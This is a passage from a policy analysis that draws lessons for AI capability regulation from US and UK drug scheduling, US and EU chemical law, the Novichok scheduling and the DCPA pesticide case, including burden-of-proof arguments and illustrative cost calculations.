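- whether the substance is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control.

If the health department recommends against controlling a drug, the DEA may not schedule it. Otherwise the DEA publishes a proposal, and people it would harm can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. They can also challenge the final rule in court.

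Section 811(h) of title 21 of the U.S. Code sets out the faster, temporary route.

| | Permanent scheduling | Temporary scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Required finding | The drug meets the criteria for a particular schedule | Control is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety |
| Factors | All eight | History of abuse, scope of abuse, risk to public health |
| Health department | Can block the decision | Can only comment |
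| Procedure | Public comment, and a hearing on request | 30 days' notice |
| Available schedules | All five | Schedule I only |
| Duration | Until somebody changes it | Two years, plus one if permanent proceedings are pending |
| Direct challenge in court | Yes | No |

When the Supreme Court decided *Touby* in 1991, a temporary order could last one year, plus six months if permanent proceedings had begun. Congress doubled both periods in 2012, raising the maximum from 18 to 36 months (DEA, *Congress Agrees To Add 26 Synthetic Drugs To Controlled Substances Act*, 2012). The delay in judicial review that the Court accepted in *Touby* can now last twice as long.

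Opponents may wait longer still, because they have to challenge the permanent rule in court and win. The DEA temporarily controlled MDMA (ecstasy) in July 1985. It made the control permanent in November 1986, although its own administrative law judge had recommended a less strict schedule. A federal appeals court set the rule aside in September 1987, 26 months after the temporary order, because the DEA had treated the lack of marketing approval as proof that MDMA had no accepted medical use. The DEA took MDMA off the schedules in January 1988 and put it back eight weeks later with a new explanation.

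### What happened to the 131 substances

The DEA's list gives these outcomes as of 17 November 2025:

| Outcome | Substances |
|---|---|
| The DEA made control permanent | 96 |
| Congress made control permanent in 2012 | 7 |
| The DEA dropped control | 3 |
| Still under temporary control | 22 |
| No later entry in the list | 3 |

Two of the dropped substances, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, were chemical relatives of fentanyl that the DEA controlled in 1985 because of their structure. The DEA let the orders expire a year later after finding no evidence that people would abuse the drugs. The other, TFMPP, was an ingredient in pills that sellers promoted as an alternative to ecstasy. The DEA controlled it in 2002 and stopped in 2004, after the health department evaluated it and did not recommend control.

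At least 103 of the 109 substances that are no longer under temporary orders ended up under permanent control. This could mean that the DEA usually picks dangerous drugs, or that mistakes are seldom noticed. A temporary order can make mistakes harder to notice, because placing a drug in Schedule I can slow the research that would reveal them. Officials at the National Institutes of Health and some research organisations told GAO that scientists can need more than a year to get all the approvals for studying a Schedule I drug.

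Politics may also favour keeping controls. Criminologists Stevens and Measham argue in *The 'drug policy ratchet'* that sanctions on new drugs typically only increase, and that politics and ideology drive this along with evidence of harm. Petitions to reclassify a permanently scheduled drug take about nine years on average, according to plaintiffs in a lawsuit over marijuana.

#### How long each route takes

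Temporary orders tend to last almost as long as the law allows. For the 24 substances that the DEA controlled temporarily before 2013 and later controlled permanently, the median gap between the two decisions was about 18 months, the legal maximum for most of that period. For the 72 such substances since then, the median was about 34 months, close to the new maximum of 36. In 2017 the DEA made control of ten stimulants permanent six days before their temporary orders were due to expire.

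The health department and the DEA had more new drugs to assess after 2012, so the longer limit may not fully explain the longer gap. Still, officials took nearly twice as long after the limit doubled. If Congress gave an AI regulator three years to confirm a temporary designation, developers should probably expect to wait for most of that time.

A missed deadline can make prosecution harder. Temporary control of another fentanyl relative, beta-hydroxy-3-methylfentanyl, expired in May 1987, and permanent control did not begin until January 1988. For those seven months, prosecutors had to rely on the Analogue Act, a separate 1986 law. It requires them to prove in each case that a substance resembles a scheduled drug in both structure and effect.

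The temporary route also takes longer to begin than its 30-day notice period suggests. In April 2023, the DEA (2023) announced that it intended to control six synthetic cannabinoids (laboratory-made drugs that imitate cannabis) and could issue an order from 4 May. It issued the order on 12 December, more than eight months after the announcement.

The permanent route can be quicker than that, but usually isn't. Between 2020 and 2023 the DEA proposed permanent Schedule I control for eight drugs that it had not controlled temporarily and that later entered the schedule. The time from proposal to control ranged from 5 to 31 months, with a median of about 15. These figures exclude the time taken by the health department's evaluation, which comes before the proposal.

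Hearings add much more time. In April 2022, the DEA proposed controlling two hallucinogens, DOC and DOI, which scientists use to study serotonin receptors. It withdrew the proposal that August and later started again. The hearing judge's recommendation, in the DEA's *Scheduling of DOI and DOC* (2025), came 38 months after the original proposal, and the DEA's list showed no final rule five months after that.

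### Use, deaths and substitution

Controlling a drug seems to reduce demand for it. *U-47700 and Its Analogs*, a review of synthetic opioids, reports that demand for a new opioid typically falls once the law restricts it. U-47700 appeared in about 41 (0.8%) of the 5,152 opioid overdose deaths that a study recorded in the second half of 2016. The DEA placed it under temporary control that November.

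It is much harder to show that total harm falls, because sellers and users switch to something else. A DEA official told the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2017) that traffickers often respond to a temporary order by slightly altering the drug's chemistry. In 2012, for example, Congress tried to cover new synthetic cannabinoids in advance by defining a whole class of them, partly by structure and partly by their effect on the brain's cannabinoid receptor. Since then the DEA has temporarily controlled 34 more synthetic cannabinoids.

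Users may also go back to older drugs. In 2016 the United Kingdom banned nearly all new psychoactive substances at once. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, a study of UK deaths from 2007 to 2022, concludes that users of new stimulants then appear to have returned to cocaine, and that detections of cocaine in deaths rose sharply. Researchers saw a similar return in Germany after a comparable law. The study links the return to cocaine to the "potency paradox", in which restrictions push people towards stronger alternatives. A comparison of years before and after a ban cannot exclude other causes, such as changes in the price or purity of cocaine. But the pattern is a good reason for a regulator to ask what people will use instead before it restricts anything. For AI, the substitute might be an open-weight model whose safeguards users can remove.

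### Controlling thousands of fentanyl relatives at once

Between May 2016 and 1 February 2018, the DEA temporarily controlled 16 chemical relatives of fentanyl one at a time, but traffickers kept producing new ones. On 6 February 2018, the DEA placed all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. Its definition covered any substance that differed from fentanyl by one or more of five listed chemical changes and was not already scheduled. This potentially included thousands of compounds, many of which nobody had yet made.

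#### Why the temporary order lasted seven years

The order could last only two years, or three with an extension, and the DEA could not make it permanent without the health department's eight-factor evaluation. Health officials doubted that anyone could complete an evaluation of thousands of substances, most of them unstudied. Congress therefore stepped in, and had extended the order ten times by June 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*, 2025). In July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act made the scheduling of the class permanent, almost seven and a half years after the DEA's order.

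The time limit made Congress vote repeatedly on a power that an agency had used more broadly than before, but it did not produce the missing evidence. The votes were a weak check because at least one extension was part of a large spending law, which legislators rarely reject over a single provision.

#### Harmless or useful compounds

The main scientific objection was that the definition depended on structure alone, even though small changes to a molecule can greatly alter what it does. Carfentanil, a relative of fentanyl, is 100 times as strong as fentanyl, while benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl turned out to have no potential for abuse. Researchers feared that the class might contain a new painkiller or a treatment for overdoses, and that few scientists would look for one among Schedule I drugs.

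By March 2021 the health department had evaluated 15 substances in the class and found that all 15 had a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. This supports the definition less than it seems to, because the DEA had chosen the 15 from substances that police laboratories had already found, and drugs that people buy on the street are likely to be potent. The critics cited 31 relatives of fentanyl that the DEA had scheduled by name and that would otherwise have fitted the definition. Five of these were in Schedule II because doctors use them. That sample is no more representative, since it includes drugs that companies developed as medicines, and nobody knows what share of the whole class is harmless or useful.

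DEA officials defended the structural definition because people could tell whether a new substance was illegal without waiting for tests of its effects. Health officials would have preferred a definition that included effects, so that fewer harmless substances would have to be removed from the schedule later. The choice between a compute threshold and a capability trigger for AI involves much the same tradeoff.

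Civil rights groups warned in Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021) that the policy would worsen mass incarceration and racial disparities. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that a substance acted like fentanyl, so a court could convict someone over a compound with no harmful effect.

In 2019 a group of federal agencies proposed a compromise that would have kept the class but let the health department clear a substance on four factors instead of eight. The DEA would then have had 90 days to release a substance with no potential for abuse and 180 days to act on one with low potential. Congress did not include a fast removal process in the HALT Fentanyl Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The Act did make research easier. Scientists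 with a suitable existing registration can start certain government-funded or FDA-authorised studies within 30 days of notifying the DEA, and those already studying a drug when it enters Schedule I can continue if they apply for registration within 90 days.

#### Whether the class order worked

In 2016 and 2017, police laboratories reported 7,058 encounters with fentanyl relatives that were not individually scheduled. The comparable total for 2018 and 2019 was 5,852, about 17% lower. That total includes 5,065 reports of 11 substances that the DEA had individually scheduled shortly before the class order. GAO left those 11 out of its later figure, which was therefore only 787, a misleading fall of 89%. GAO did not try to establish the cause of the fall, and China announced its own class-wide ban in 2019.

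Seizures at the US border suggest that the Chinese ban mostly shifted the trade to Mexico, if it had any effect at all. Customs officers seized fentanyl or related drugs arriving from China 352 times in fiscal year 2018 and 10 times in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. The decline in shipments from China began before the ban took effect.

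No study has shown that the class order saved lives. A member noted at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) that fentanyl-related overdose deaths had kept rising despite the order, but ordinary fentanyl accounted for much of that rise, and national statistics do not count deaths from the class separately. Prosecutors made little use of the order at first. Federal courts sentenced two people for trafficking substances in the class in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, compared with 895 and 1,023 for ordinary fentanyl. Supporters could answer that a ban will produce few prosecutions if it deters people from making new drugs.

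New opioids have meanwhile appeared outside the definition. Since August 2020 the DEA has temporarily controlled 19 nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids with a different chemical structure. This fits the theory that sellers moved to substances the class did not cover, although they might have tried selling nitazenes anyway. A 2019 bill would instead have defined the class by effect, covering drugs that activate the same brain receptor as morphine. That definition would probably have covered the nitazenes too, but someone would have had to test each one.

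### Kratom

Kratom is a tree from Southeast Asia whose leaves act as a stimulant in small doses and more like an opioid in large ones. Many Americans take it for pain or to avoid withdrawal from opioids. On 31 August 2016 the DEA announced that it intended to place kratom's two main active compounds, mitragynine and 7-hydroxymitragynine, in Schedule I temporarily, possibly within 30 days. Its evidence included 660 calls to poison centres over six years.

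Section 811(h) did not require the DEA to consider public comments, but users and sellers of kratom organised against its plan to control the drug temporarily. More than 140,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and dozens of members of Congress objected. On 13 October the DEA withdrew the plan, invited comments and asked the Food and Drug Administration to speed up its evaluation. More than 23,000 people commented. The health department recommended permanent control in 2017 but withdrew the recommendation in 2018, partly because scientists still disagreed about how dangerous kratom was by itself.

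Later evidence does not settle whether the DEA was right to retreat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined about 27,000 overdose deaths from July 2016 to December 2017 and found kratom in 152. Medical examiners listed it as a cause in 91, but most of these people had also taken other drugs, and tests detected only kratom in seven. A ban might have prevented some of these deaths, but it might also have sent people who used kratom as a substitute for opioids back to heroin or fentanyl. In July 2025 the Food and Drug Administration proposed a narrower measure that would control concentrated 7-hydroxymitragynine products but not kratom leaf.

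The 30 days' notice gave people time to object, even though the law gave them no right to a hearing. That protection is uneven, because kratom had millions of users and an industry to speak for it, whereas almost nobody defends a synthetic opioid that appeared six months ago. A widely used AI model would also have many defenders, and its developer would be far better at lobbying than the kratom sellers were. But a regulator could not safely give 30 days' notice before restricting a model whose weights anyone can download, because people would use the time to copy it.

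### Temporary orders in the United Kingdom

Britain adopted a similar power in 2011. The home secretary can make a temporary class drug order if people are misusing a drug, or are likely to, and the misuse has or could have harmful effects. She must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a statutory body of outside experts, or have received a recommendation from it. In urgent cases she can act on the advice of its chair or other members instead of the full council. The council aims to advise within 20 working days.

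An order takes effect immediately but lapses unless both houses of Parliament approve it within 40 sitting days. It lasts for up to 12 months while the council prepares a full assessment. Ministers can extend the restrictions beyond 12 months by making a new order when the first one expires, as they did in 2016 when the council wanted more evidence about a group of stimulants.

Britain has moved much earlier than the United States on several drugs. It temporarily controlled methoxetamine, an anaesthetic-like drug, in April 2012 and made control permanent in February 2013. The DEA never issued a temporary order for methoxetamine and did not control it until July 2022. Britain temporarily controlled the stimulants methiopropamine and ethylphenidate in 2015, while the DEA scheduled them in 2023 and 2024 respectively. This does not prove that the British procedure is faster, since these drugs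 may have been less common in America.

The British expert council has less power over permanent scheduling than the US health department, because ministers may reject its advice. In 2023, ministers banned nitrous oxide against the council's recommendation. The difference is smaller for temporary orders, on which the US health department can also only comment. The British council also advises before the order takes effect, and its advice is normally public. A minister who ignores it has to defend that decision in Parliament.

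The British temporary regime is also milder than the American one. Possessing a temporary class drug for personal use is not an offence, although the police can confiscate it, and the main penalties are for people who make, import or sell it. The DEA must put a temporarily scheduled drug in Schedule I, the strictest schedule, at the point when it knows least about the drug. An AI law could follow the British approach. A provisional designation could block sales to new customers or restrict the most dangerous uses, and a complete ban on the model could be reserved for the final decision.

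### Why act before the evidence is complete

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a newly discovered AI capability is dangerous. If it is, leaving it unrestricted will cause $2 billion of harm a month. Restricting it costs developers and users $150 million a month whether it is dangerous or not. These figures are invented to illustrate the argument.

The restriction costs $150 million a month and prevents expected harm of 0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million a month. Its expected net benefit is therefore $50 million a month, even though the capability is probably harmless. The break-even probability is 150 ÷ 2,000, or 7.5%.

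If the capability is harmless, a 45-day restriction wastes $225 million, while a three-year restriction wastes $5.4 billion, 24 times as much. A provisional order therefore lets the regulator act on a 10% chance of danger without wasting $5.4 billion in the other 90% of cases, provided that the regulator uses the 45 days to find out whether the capability is dangerous.

Assume that a 45-day study always reveals the truth and that the regulator then does the right thing. Compared with never restricting the capability, the expected gain over three years is:

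| Policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Restrict for three years without review | $1.80 billion |
| Study for 45 days, then decide | $6.38 billion |
| Restrict for 45 days while studying, then decide | $6.46 billion |

Most of the expected gain comes from the review rather than from acting early. Restricting the capability during the study adds only $75 million. Failing to review would cost more than $4.6 billion, because in nine cases out of ten the regulator would keep a harmless capability restricted for another 34 and a half months.

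Acting early is worth far more if the harm would be sudden or irreversible. For example, if a developer might publish the model's weights during the study, the regulator could lose its only chance to prevent the harm. Acting early is also worth more if the study is slow. If the study took 15 months, the median for permanent drug scheduling, restricting the capability in the meantime would add $750 million in value.

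If the probability were 5%, restricting during the study would lose money on average, and the regulator should investigate first. The calculation's most doubtful assumption, given the history of drug substitution, is that the restriction prevents all the harm. If it prevents less than 75%, perhaps because users switch to another model, restricting loses money on average even at a probability of 10%. A milder restriction that cost $30 million a month and prevented just as much harm would lower the break-even probability to 1.5%.

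The regulator also has to be willing to admit mistakes. If it acted whenever the probability of danger was 10%, a good review would lift about nine restrictions in ten. Of the 109 substances whose temporary orders have ended, the DEA has dropped only 3. Either it waits for much stronger evidence than a 10% chance or its reviews miss many errors, and it is impossible to tell which from the outcomes alone. An AI regulator that confirmed nearly all its provisional designations would face the same doubt. It could respond more convincingly if it recorded its estimate of the probability of danger with each order, so that others could later compare the estimates with the results.

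### A molecule stays the same, but a capability does not

A chemist can determine whether a seized powder contains isotonitazene, and another laboratory should get the same answer. When the DEA controls the drug, people know what they may not sell. Evidence about its effects applies to every sample because the molecule always has the same structure.

A capability has no fixed identity comparable to a drug's chemical structure. Suppose a regulator designates the ability to break into a standard test network in at least 20% of attempts. In March a model succeeds in 12% and stays outside the stricter regime. In June a user connects the same model to better software tools, and it succeeds in 30%. Nobody has changed the model itself, but it now meets the definition. The regulator would also have to test every other model separately, because it cannot infer a model's capabilities from the model's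 name or design.

The drug law's procedure for ending a designation is harder to copy for AI because test results can go out of date. Once tests had shown that benzylfentanyl was not a drug of abuse, that finding remained true. (The DEA began regulating it again in 2020, but only as an ingredient for making fentanyl.) A finding that an AI model cannot do something dangerous may be out of date within months. A finding that a model is dangerous can also go out of date, if defenders repair the flaws that made its skill dangerous. A regulator would need to date each test and reopen the decision when better tools or defences would change the result enough to matter.

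The drug timetable fits AI badly for the same reason. The DEA has typically taken 34 months to confirm a temporary order, and a developer could replace its leading model several times in that period. Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models trail the leading ones by six to seven months in hacking skills, so anyone might be able to download an equivalent model within the first year of a two-year order. A temporary AI designation would need to expire within months, and the regulator would have to begin the tests for the final decision on the day it issued the order.

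## The burden of proof and the record of chemical regulation

A regulator that imposes a temporary restriction soon has to justify it with evidence, and for AI most of that evidence is on the developer's computers. The result then depends on the burden of proof, meaning who must prove what, and who loses if it isn't proved. Whether the product stays on sale while the evidence is missing matters just as much in practice.

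Lawmakers have assigned the burden of proof for chemicals in several ways. Some laws leave a chemical on the market until a regulator proves that it is harmful, while others restrict it until its manufacturer supplies evidence of safety.

These rules change a company's incentive to test its products. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer will earn $100 million a month from a model for another year, or $1.2 billion in total. A thorough safety test costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of finding a danger that would make the regulator stop sales. If the developer can sell the model until the regulator proves harm, and only the developer can run the test, running it costs the developer an average of $5 million + 0.1 × $1.2 billion = $125 million and brings in no extra revenue. If the developer can't sell the model without the test, running it is worth an average of 0.9 × $1.2 billion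 − $5 million = $1.075 billion.

Developers have some reason to test their models whether the burden of proof falls on them or on the regulator, because they risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations. A drawback of requiring them to provide evidence of safety is that they will want tests their models are likely to pass.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act before 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce stay on the market without review. To restrict one, the EPA had to find that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately.

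A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA and could start production after 90 days unless the agency acted. The EPA made a formal decision on only about 20% of these notices, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). Companies did not have to test a chemical before sending a notice, and the EPA estimated in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data.

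The EPA could require tests, but usually only by issuing a rule. It first had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment were substantially exposed. The agency therefore often needed evidence about a chemical before it could require tests. In the first three decades, it required them for only about 200 of the older chemicals.

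In the Act's first 40 years, the EPA used its main power to restrict five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals: PCBs, chlorofluorocarbons in aerosols, dioxin waste, hexavalent chromium in cooling systems, and asbestos. Congress itself had ordered the PCB ban, and a court overturned most of the asbestos ban.

### The 1991 asbestos judgment

The EPA spent ten years preparing the asbestos ban. It reviewed more than a hundred studies, held public hearings and in 1989 issued a rule that would end almost all uses of asbestos in three stages. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 after discounting future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

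Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, accepted that asbestos was toxic and that the EPA could use the Act against it. But he overturned the ban, mainly because the agency had compared it only with no further regulation. He read "least burdensome" to mean that the EPA had to start with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and work out the costs and benefits of each stricter one before choosing a ban.

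He also objected to the EPA's calculations. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or roughly $43 million to $76 million each. The EPA argued that lives saved after 2000 justified the cost, but it had not tried to count them. It had also refused to assess the harm from substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer. And it had adopted one method of estimating exposure only after the hearings closed.

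Congress had made the EPA's task harder by requiring "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The agency did not have to prove that its conclusion was more likely than not to be correct, but Smith considered the standard stricter than ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review. He also thought a ban needed more justification than a milder rule.

Some of his criticisms were fair. A regulator should ask what people will use instead, as the history of drug scheduling also suggests. But if the EPA could not meet the test after ten years of work on one of the best-studied carcinogens, it had little hope of meeting it for a less familiar chemical. Rothschild (2024) notes that after 1991 the agency never again tried to ban a chemical under the old law. The court did let the EPA ban products that companies had already stopped making, a point the agency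 asked the judges to clarify (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992).

An AI statute with a "least burdensome" clause could create the same difficulty. Before holding back a model, the regulator would have to show that customer checks, usage monitoring and stronger safeguards would each be inadequate. The developer would have nearly all the data on how well those measures worked.

### The 2016 amendment and its deadlines

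Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. The EPA now decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering cost, although it still considers cost when choosing how to regulate it. It can order a company to run tests without first issuing a rule. It also has to evaluate existing chemicals on a timetable, normally three years for the evaluation and two more for a final rule.

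Congress reversed the default for new chemicals, so a company can no longer start production just because 90 days have passed. It must wait until the EPA has decided whether the chemical presents a risk. If the EPA is late, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still can't start production.

The EPA has missed most of its deadlines. GAO found that it defined the scope of its first ten evaluations on time but completed only one of the ten evaluations by the deadline. Asbestos was one of the first ten:

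| Step | Deadline | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the evaluation | June 2017 | June 2017 |
| Evaluation | June 2020 | December 2020 |
| Proposed rule | December 2021 | April 2022 |
| Final rule | December 2022 | March 2024 |

The record on new chemicals was worse. Of the reviews that the EPA completed from 2017 to 2022, typically less than 10% took 90 days or less. The agency blamed a staff shortage, since its work had grown much faster than its budget. Lawsuits and policy changes also contributed. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA’s Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) still lists limited resources and inefficient reviews among the obstacles to chemical safety.

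The reversal changed who is harmed by these delays. When the EPA is late with an existing chemical, people remain exposed to it, but when it is late with a new one, the company loses sales and the public may lose a safer product. If an AI regulator had to approve models before they reached the market, similar delays would do more damage than the EPA's do, because a model can become outdated in months. A law requiring such approval therefore needs a well-staffed regulator from the start.

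### Two chemical rules in the same court

In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. The ban gave some chlorine producers up to 12 years to change their equipment. Industry groups sued because they considered the ban too strict, as did a union and public health groups that considered it too weak.

In February 2025 the court paused the case so that the Trump administration's new officials could review the rule, and in June the EPA said it would rewrite parts of it, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The changes could have taken two and a half years, but the agency dropped the plan in July (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025). By June 2026 its lawyers were defending the ban in court (Borst, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*, 2026).

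On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge because none of the challengers had shown standing, the right to bring the case. Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that the industry groups had not even explained in their opening brief who their members were or how the ban hurt them. Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that this is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal. But the court never considered the evidence for the ban, so the result doesn't show that the 2016 amendment solved the EPA's problems of proof.

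Another panel of the same court had reviewed the evidence for a similar rule in September and ruled against the EPA. That rule prohibited 40 of 53 uses of methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, and strictly limited the rest. The judges cancelled both the rule and the risk finding behind it, citing errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence (Bergeson, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, 2026). The EPA had told the court in May 2025 that it would no longer defend two of its positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

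Two of the court's objections would matter for AI. The first was that the EPA had made one finding for the whole chemical. The judges held that it had to find an unreasonable risk in each use. A general-purpose model has far more than 53 uses, and nobody could list them all. Congress would need to state that the regulator's finding concerns a capability, so that a court could not require a separate finding for each use.

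The other objection was to the EPA's assumption that workers did not wear protective equipment, for which the court found too little evidence (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). According to GAO, the EPA assumed this because some employers ignored workplace safety rules and the rules did not cover some workers, such as the self-employed. The EPA's 2020 evaluation had generally assumed that workers did wear the equipment, and still found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses.

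An AI regulator must similarly choose whether to assume that a model's safeguards will work. The European Commission discounts them when it decides whether a model presents systemic risk. If an American statute did not address this, a developer could argue that the regulator had no evidence that the model's safeguards would fail. Congress could avoid the dispute by telling the regulator to assess capabilities without safeguards.

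### Milder measures that need less proof

The EPA can issue a significant new use rule without finding an unreasonable risk. It names a use of a chemical and considers factors such as how much companies would produce and how exposure would change. Anyone who wants to start that use must notify the agency at least 90 days ahead and, since 2016, wait for its decision. The EPA used this power in 2019 to stop companies from returning to abandoned uses of asbestos without a review.

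A rule of this kind can't affect a use already under way. The EPA therefore usually uses the proposal date as the cut-off, so companies can't escape the rule by starting the use during the comment period.

An AI regulator could use the same approach when a developer changes how it offers a model, for example by publishing the weights of a model previously available only through its own servers. Before making the change, the developer would have to notify the regulator and supply test results. No one would lose an existing business, which makes a low standard of proof easier to justify. But this power would not help against a dangerous capability in a model already on sale.

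The Superfund law, which governs the clean-up of contaminated land, also requires less proof. The EPA can designate a substance as hazardous if its release "may present substantial danger" to health or the environment. In 2024 it used this power for the first time, on PFOA and PFOS, the two most common "forever chemicals". The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 18 August 2026, rejecting industry's argument that the EPA had no legal basis for it, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules* reports.

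This designation requires companies to report significant chemical releases and can make polluters pay for the cleanup, but it bans nothing. Although one victory under a different statute does not prove that courts find "may" easier to accept, Congress could reasonably use similar wording for AI duties such as testing and reporting, and require a firmer finding before a regulator blocks a model's release.

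### Europe's candidate list and safeguard clause

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and puts more of the burden on companies. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data. It may not sell the substance without the data, a rule the law titles "no data, no market".

Regulators can then place a substance on a candidate list of "substances of very high concern". A member state, or the European Chemicals Agency at the Commission's request, prepares a file showing that the substance has certain dangerous properties, such as causing cancer or persisting in the environment and building up in living things. Other member states and the public can comment. If national experts agree unanimously, the agency adds the substance to the list. Otherwise, the matter goes to the Commission. The list had 250 entries by June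 2025.

To list a substance, the regulator does not have to estimate how many people it will harm, so the candidate list resembles a capability trigger for AI more than a forecast of harm. The immediate consequences of listing are also mild. Suppliers must tell business customers if a product contains more than 0.1% of the substance, and must tell consumers who ask.

The burden shifts further if the Commission later moves the substance to a second list. After a set date, companies need an authorisation to use it. To get one, they must show either that they adequately control the risk or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. The Commission has moved only about a quarter of the candidate substances. So many companies applied to keep using hexavalent chromium that in 2023 the Commission asked the agency to prepare an ordinary restriction instead, which puts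 the burden of proof back on the regulator.

The data companies submit can be poor. German government scientists found in 2018 that about a third of the registration files they examined for high-volume chemicals lacked required information. The EU has since raised the share of files that the agency must check from 5% to 20%. A rule of "no tests, no release" for AI would have the same weakness if the regulator accepted developers' reports without checking them.

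The safeguard clause in Article 129 of REACH lets a member state provisionally restrict a substance if it has good reason to believe urgent action is essential, even when the company has met all its other duties. The member state must immediately send its reasons and evidence to the Commission, which has 60 days to approve the measure for a limited period or order its withdrawal. If the Commission approves a restriction on sale or use, the member state must submit a full case for an EU-wide restriction within three months.

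France used the clause in 2013 against ammonium salts in cellulose insulation, which were releasing ammonia into people's homes. The Commission approved the French measure that October, and an EU-wide restriction followed in June 2016. The clause lets a government act on incomplete evidence but gives it three months to complete the case. A government can study insulation without the manufacturer's help but not an unreleased model, so an AI version would also need to make the developer hand over its test data within those three months.

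### Adding Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules of chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. For the convention's first two decades, these schedules did not include Novichok agents, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. The Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the programme in 1992 and published chemical structures in 2008. But in 2013 the scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed; the people who had the evidence had no reason to supply it.

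The schedules changed only after an attack:

- 4 March 2018: Attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A woman who came across the poison later died in July.
- 16 October 2018: The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the strictest.
- 30 November 2018: Russia, which denied responsibility for the attack, made a proposal of its own.
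- 14 January 2019: The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the joint proposal.
- April 2019: Russia objected, which sent the decision to a conference of all the member countries.
- 27 November 2019: The conference adopted the joint proposal and a revised version of Russia's by consensus.
- 7 June 2020: The changes took effect.

The process took 27 months from the attack, although the chemistry was not in serious dispute by the end. Russia's objection delayed the change but could not block it, because the conference could have approved it by a two-thirds vote.

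The delay did less harm than it might have, because the convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it was on a schedule. Adding the agents to a schedule made them subject to declarations and inspections. An AI law could similarly combine a general ban on knowingly releasing a model that gives substantial help to mass-casualty attacks with a list of capabilities that require reports and inspections. A developer that found a new danger in its own tests would then have a duty to act even if the regulator had not yet heard of it.

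### DCPA and eleven years of missing studies

American pesticide law puts the burden on manufacturers to show that their products do not cause unreasonable harm. The case of the weedkiller DCPA, sold as Dacthal for crops such as broccoli and onions, shows that this rule may achieve little by itself.

In January 2013 the EPA ordered AMVAC, the only manufacturer of DCPA, to supply more than 20 studies. One, due by January 2016, was a study of how DCPA affects the thyroid in adult, young and unborn rats. AMVAC sent some studies that the EPA considered inadequate and did not send others. The EPA waited until April 2022 to begin suspending the product over the missing data. The thyroid study arrived that August, more than six and a half years late.

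The study showed that DCPA could harm a developing foetus at doses lower than those that affected the mother. In 2023 the EPA estimated that some pregnant workers could be exposed to 4 to 20 times the amount it considered safe for the foetus, which could cause low birth weight and impaired brain development. It briefly suspended the product that year because data were still missing, and warned farmworkers in April 2024. On 6 August 2024 it suspended all sales and use immediately, its first emergency order of this kind in almost 40 years.

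AMVAC kept selling the product for most of the eleven and a half years after the EPA's request. The company was responsible for much of the delay, but the EPA took six years to act on the missed deadline and almost two more to act on the study. Although the law placed the burden of proof on AMVAC, the public was exposed to the risk while the proof was missing.

To avoid this, an AI statute could make the penalty for a missed test automatic. A developer that failed to deliver a required test by the deadline would have to stop accepting new customers the next day, unless the regulator granted a short extension and published its reasons. The regulator would then have to act to allow new sales rather than to stop them.

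### When the chemical-facility programme lapsed

Inaction by Congress can also end a restriction. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security ran a programme to keep terrorists from stealing or blowing up dangerous chemicals. Facilities had to report holding more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals, and the department designated the most dangerous facilities as high-risk. By 2023 there were about 3,200 high-risk facilities, which had to write security plans, accept inspections and have people with access checked against a terrorist watchlist.

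The programme's legal authority lapsed on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The department could no longer enforce the security plans or inspect the facilities, and it stopped checking about 9,000 names a month. Before the lapse, more than a third of its inspections had found at least one security gap. Congress had still not restored the programme two years later.

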